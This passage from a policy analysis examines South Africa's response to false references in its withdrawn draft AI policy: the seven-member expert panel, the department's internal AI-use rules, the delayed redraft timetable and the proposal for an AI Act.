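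Jordan-Dyani promised to communicate the outcome, and she could do so without identifying the officials. She could report how many people had faced charges, what the charges were, how each case ended, and whether any of those charged were responsible for quality assurance.

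## The expert panel, the new AI rules and the delayed redraft

Disciplining two officials would not by itself produce an AI policy or keep false references out of the next one, so on 26 May the department presented MPs with two further remedies. A panel of outside experts would help it rewrite the draft, and internal rules would cover the use of AI. The department also presented a timetable, which had slipped by September.

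### The seven members

Malatsi announced the panel in his budget speech on 12 May. The table combines descriptions of its members from Mzekandaba's report of the hearing and MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026).

| Member | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) and head of its MIND Institute | AI and robotics |
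| Vukosi Marivate | Professor at the University of Pretoria and director of its AI institute | AI and data science |
| Alison Gillwald | Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town | Digital governance |
| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans | Competition law |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission | National planning |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) | Cybersecurity |
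| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys | Data privacy and cyberlaw |

Some reports, including ITWeb's account of the MPs' complaints, give the number of members as six, although Mzekandaba had named all seven on ITWeb a day earlier. The lower figure probably excludes the chair. The CSIR, a state research body, also named only six people when it announced Mtsweni's appointment, leaving out Rosman.

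The panel is well qualified to judge evidence about AI but less representative of the people a policy would affect. In Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*, Rosman says the drafting should draw on research, industry, civil society, law, labour and the public sector. Labour is most clearly missing from his own panel, and jobs were among the first things MPs asked about when the department briefed them in February.

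The department told MPs that panel members had to submit conflict-of-interest declarations, according to Moonstone. Rosman's institute received R17.5 million in research grants from Google in 2025, and MyBroadband links both him and Marivate to Lelapa AI, a South African AI company. Irvine's firm presumably has technology clients with views on regulation. None of this is improper, and a panel without such ties would probably know much less about AI. But a declaration is useful only if someone acts on it, for example by keeping a member out of a discussion of tax breaks for AI companies. The coverage does not mention who reads the declarations or what happens when one reveals a conflict.

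### What the panel does, and what the department keeps

Jeanette Morwane told MPs that the panel would advise the minister, and that a team in the department would write the new draft. Mzekandaba lists five tasks for the panel:

1. Assess whether the positions in the withdrawn draft are sound, whether the evidence for them is adequate, and whether they fit international practice and a "framing document" from the department.
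2. Identify what the department should revise, expand or remove, and give reasons.
3. Recommend verified, published sources to replace the fictitious ones and strengthen the evidence.
4. Give written opinions on questions that the minister refers to it.
5. Review the new draft and a discussion document, then issue a final opinion on whether they reflect its recommendations and whether any material concerns remain.

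The framing document sets out the government's priorities, the legal principles and the direction of the review. The department therefore influences the panel's work at the start and also controls the final text. Rosman told MyBroadband in June that, under the terms of reference, the department is "not obligated to do everything we say", and that he did not yet know how much influence the panel would have.

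This is normal for an advisory body, because Malatsi, not the panel, has to answer to Parliament for the policy. But it makes the panel's final opinion important, since the panel could use it to object if the department had ignored its advice. The public would benefit only if the department or the panel published the opinion, and coverage of the hearing mentions no promise to do so.

The instruction to replace the fictitious sources is slightly odd. The text of the withdrawn draft cites none of the seven false articles, so no claim needs a substitute source. Replacing them with real articles would make the list accurate without giving the policy a better foundation. It might also repeat the habit that Dirk Brand suspected in April, of finding academic support for a text after writing it. The panel could avoid this by asking what evidence there is for each proposal, which its other tasks allow.

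### What MPs objected to

MPs asked Malatsi how he had selected the panel's members. He replied that he had looked for a balance of academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity, but did not explain how he had found the members. Eleven days later, Rosman told MyBroadband that the minister had hand-picked the panel and personally asked each of the seven to take part.

There is a reasonable case for choosing people this way, since an open call for nominations would have taken weeks and Malatsi wanted to avoid a long period without a policy. The disadvantage is that a minister whose own office had missed the false references picked the people who would review the document. This matters less because none of the panel's five tasks involves judging how the references got through.

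The selection method has continued to draw criticism. In *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy*, Malisa-van der Walt (2026), a researcher at Stellenbosch University's Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, described the appointments as "an effort to manage the crisis". Malisa-van der Walt saw winning back public trust as the main task for the new draft.

Malatsi had a better answer on cost. The panel members would be unpaid, and the department would pay only for logistics such as transport and venues. This largely settles the concern about money, but it limits what the department can demand of them. Under the plan the department gave MPs, seven people with other jobs would examine an 86-page policy theme by theme, agree on recommendations and review a new draft between June and October.

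Some MPs would have preferred a larger meeting of interested groups (a colloquium) to a small panel. Malatsi defended the panel as "a manageable team" and said the department would still consult others. Morwane added that broader engagement would happen outside the panel's process.

A colloquium would let unions, companies and campaigners argue about what the policy should do, but hardly anyone at a large meeting looks up sources. A panel of seven can divide that work among its members. Tyronne McCrindle and News24's reporters, who sat on neither kind of body, were able to find the false references because the department had published the reference list. That is an argument for letting outsiders see the new text early, whatever meetings the department holds.

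### The admission about capability

MPs also asked whether the department's need for outside experts meant the government lacked the capability to lead policy in a field changing as quickly as AI. "The truth of the matter is we don't [have it]," Malatsi replied. He said he hoped officials would learn from the experts during the review, so that the department gained more expertise of its own as well as a policy.

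There was independent evidence that policy work was a weak point. In November 2025, the department told the committee that it had met only 13 of its 24 targets for the first quarter of the financial year (Musgrave, 2025, *MPs question communications department over bureaucratic delays*). It had done worst in information and communications technology policy and research. Missing targets doesn't show that the work was bad, but the problem evidently went beyond a shortage of AI specialists.

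If so, a panel on AI is a narrow remedy. In the budget speech in which he announced the panel, Malatsi told MPs that the department was also finalising a policy on audiovisual services and media. The panel has no role in checking that policy's sources.

The transfer of skills could have a more lasting effect, but it depends on details that Malatsi is not reported to have given, such as which officials would work with the panel and for how long. An official would probably learn much more from seeing Gillwald or Marivate reject a weak source than from receiving a list of approved sources by email.

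### Which failures the panel can fix

The panel's members know the research well enough to recognise an implausible article in the redraft's references and to judge whether a real one supports the claim it is cited for. Nobody is known to have made that second check on the withdrawn draft.

It is less certain that the panel will check every reference in the new draft. The Citizen quotes Malatsi as saying that it would "authenticate all references", but the panel's formal tasks are narrower. It recommends verified sources before the department writes, and afterwards gives an opinion on whether the text reflects its advice. If a drafter added an article in between, the panel would have to look it up on its own initiative, as a possible "material concern". Confirming that each work exists is also a poor use of seven specialists, since a junior official could do it in about half a day.

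Officials could still change the list after the panel's final opinion, while the draft was before the Presidency and Cabinet. Someone in the department would need to compare the published version with the one the panel had seen.

None of this creates a check on the department's next policy, but an arrangement like New Zealand's could. There, the Government Chief Digital Officer appoints members of an AI expert advisory panel for up to two years and may ask them to review other agencies' AI-related work. Like South Africa's panel, it only advises, and it reviews what the officer sends it, so it could catch a false reference only if it were asked to review the document. But it continues after any single document is finished, whereas South Africa's panel, on the terms presented to MPs, has no obvious role once the AI policy is done.

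### The department's rules on AI

TechCentral reported that Malatsi promised in his budget speech to enforce "an internal responsible AI use policy" and to review how the department develops policies.

Reports of the hearing two weeks later disagreed about whether these rules were already in force. The Citizen wrote that the department had imposed them, which agrees with Mzekandaba's account but not with Moonstone's. All three could be right if managers had approved general principles and officials were still working out the procedures. The department does not appear to have published the principles or the procedures, so outsiders have to rely on what Jordan-Dyani told MPs.

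According to Moonstone, she described three main elements. Officials would have to disclose their use of AI, there would be a process for validating its output, and whoever put that output into official work would be accountable for it. She also wanted staff to have a consistent understanding of when they may use AI. These are sensible subjects for rules, but as described they lack detail. "Validating" a reference could mean finding the article and reading it, or only glancing at the entry to see whether it looks right. The withdrawn draft's reviewers may have done roughly the latter.

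The most important detail is whether anyone has to verify a document when nobody has declared using AI. Moonstone reported that the department's expectations would apply "whenever AI tools are used in official work". Taken literally, such a rule would not have led reviewers to the false references, because they did not know anybody had used AI. Malatsi seemed to recognise this problem when he told MPs that the department also needed its own checks, and Jordan-Dyani wanted to move beyond self-disclosure.

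The department therefore intends to check undeclared work, but there is no public evidence that its rules require this. A simple rule could require a named official, other than the drafter, to look up every reference before a policy leaves the department, whether or not anyone has declared using AI.

Australia's Department of Finance has tied disclosure of AI use more closely to checking. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that staff don't have to disclose AI use in routine drafting or summarising if a staff member reviews and approves the result. They must disclose it if no subject expert has checked the content, or if readers could mistake the content for human work. They must also complete a course before using AI tools.

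The Australian approach makes declarations useful because readers can take them as a sign that the content may need checking. If staff declare every corrected comma, as a strict reading of Malatsi's rule would require, reviewers might soon ignore declarations. But the Australian exemption depends heavily on how officials interpret the word "reviews". An official who read ChatGPT's version of a policy, found it fluent and approved it might honestly believe that no disclosure was necessary, even if the references were false.

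### Training and guidance across government

Jordan-Dyani told MPs that the department was working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on a broader approach to AI. That approach could cover the rest of government, which the DCDT's own rules and Home Affairs' planned checks would not.

A speech in Parliament in July 2024, published by the People's Assembly, mentions that the school was already running masterclasses to make public servants aware of AI. It also names the DCDT among several bodies compiling good practice on digital government. The masterclasses were therefore available before anyone added the fictitious references to the draft policy. Whether either suspended official had attended one is unknown. If they had, more courses of the same kind would be unlikely to help, but if they had not, the department might only need to make the courses compulsory.

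Researchers outside government have also been working on guidance. *SU team develops principles for AI use in government*, from the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University, lists fabricated references among the risks for public servants and briefly explains how they arise, which is what the policy's drafters most needed to know.

Jordan-Dyani pointed out that rules of this kind were supposed to fall under the national AI policy. While the policy is delayed, departments have to write their own.

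### How the timetable slipped

Under the plan the department showed MPs, the panel would start work in June and complete its recommendations by August. Officials would finish drafting in September, and the panel would review the draft in October. Cabinet would consider it in November or December, and the department would publish it in January 2027.

| Step | Plan on 26 May 2026 | Position by November 2026 |
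|---|---|---|
| New draft complete | September 2026 | Deadline of 30 November |
| Draft before Cabinet | November to December 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Public comment | January 2027 | After Cabinet's approval, not before March 2027 |
| Final policy | By 31 March 2027 | After the comment period; no firm date |

The timetable was hard to believe even in May. Malatsi told MPs that he wanted a finished policy by the end of the financial year, which is 31 March 2027. The public had about two months to comment on the first draft. If the department allowed two months again from January, it would have a few weeks at most to read the comments, revise the policy, get the Presidency's final sign-off and return to Cabinet. The department had set the same deadline in February and did not change it despite losing most of a year.

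Schutters reported that at the GovTech conference in September, Malatsi was committed to putting the new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year. He had previously aimed to finish the whole process by then, but now Cabinet would only be getting its first look at a draft, so the delay was longer than a move from November to March suggests.

The later dates come from two reports at the end of October. Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reported that the draft was due to go to Cabinet by March and that public comment would come only after that. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, added that the text would not be published until Cabinet approved it. By early December, it was not publicly known whether the team had met its November deadline.

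Some of this delay may reflect a more realistic timetable. The May plan left about a month between the panel's last review and Cabinet, but the first draft had needed around seven weeks after the Presidency certified it. The new dates allow up to four months for the same stage.

If Cabinet approves the draft in late March 2027 and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies publishes it sixteen days later, as it did with the first draft, the public could comment from mid-April until about mid-June, a year after the original deadline. In the withdrawn draft, the department planned to issue guidelines and put the main rules for high-risk AI into effect during 2026/27, then complete everything else in 2027/28. It will almost certainly reach the end of 2026/27 without an adopted policy on which to base those rules.

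Keeping the text unpublished until Cabinet approves it also repeats the order of events in 2026, when outsiders first saw the reference list after ministers had approved the draft. The panel should see the list earlier this time, which is an improvement. But the department could publish the list separately before Cabinet meets, without revealing proposals that ministers had not yet discussed. Anyone could then check it in an afternoon.

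### The committee in November and the idea of an AI Act

In November the committee tried to find out how the redraft was going. TechCentral reported on the 24th that the officials responsible had told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. Whitehead (2026) gave the same account that day in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. Parliament does not appear to have published a record of the meeting.

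"No mandate" presumably means that neither the minister nor the director-general had authorised the officials to speak about the draft, so it would be unfair to blame the officials personally. The department might have wanted to keep the text confidential until Cabinet had seen it, but that would not explain why it told MPs nothing at all. In February it had briefed the same committee on the first draft before Cabinet considered it. Without disclosing any proposals, it could have said whether the panel had finished its review and whether the drafters would meet their deadline.

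The committee has the constitutional power to require a report even if officials lack their managers' permission to talk, and it could also call Malatsi. Jordan-Dyani had promised MPs updates on the investigation at the May hearing, so sending officials who could not speak was likely to damage what trust remained.

At the same meeting, MPs considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, but the reports do not mention a decision to pursue it. An Act could directly impose duties on companies and departments, whereas a policy sets out what the government intends to do, and most of its promises bind nobody until Parliament passes a law or a regulator makes rules under an existing one.

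It could also change the sector-by-sector approach to regulation that Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) attributed to the government in February. A single Act could keep the existing authorities and give them common rules, or it could create a new regulator, as the withdrawn draft proposed.

Khusela Sangoni Diko, the committee's chair, had already argued for active regulation. In a July speech, she described governance as a strategic advantage in AI rather than a constraint on innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). Her position is compatible with an AI Act, though a statute is harder to adapt than a policy because only Parliament can amend it.

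Malatsi's party, the DA, also supports legislation. Its *AI Policy* (2026), dated July, promises a regulatory body, guidelines for AI in government and new laws on the ethical use of AI. The party also argues there that the government's policy framework overregulates the industry. The ANC and the DA could therefore agree that South Africa needs an AI law but disagree about almost all of its contents.

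Section 73 of the Constitution allows a committee of the National Assembly to introduce a bill itself, so MPs would not have to wait for the department. They would control the timetable, but they would have to find their own drafters and evidence, and would not have the panel's work unless the department shared it. The bill's text would also be public while it went through Parliament, so people could check its sources before MPs voted.
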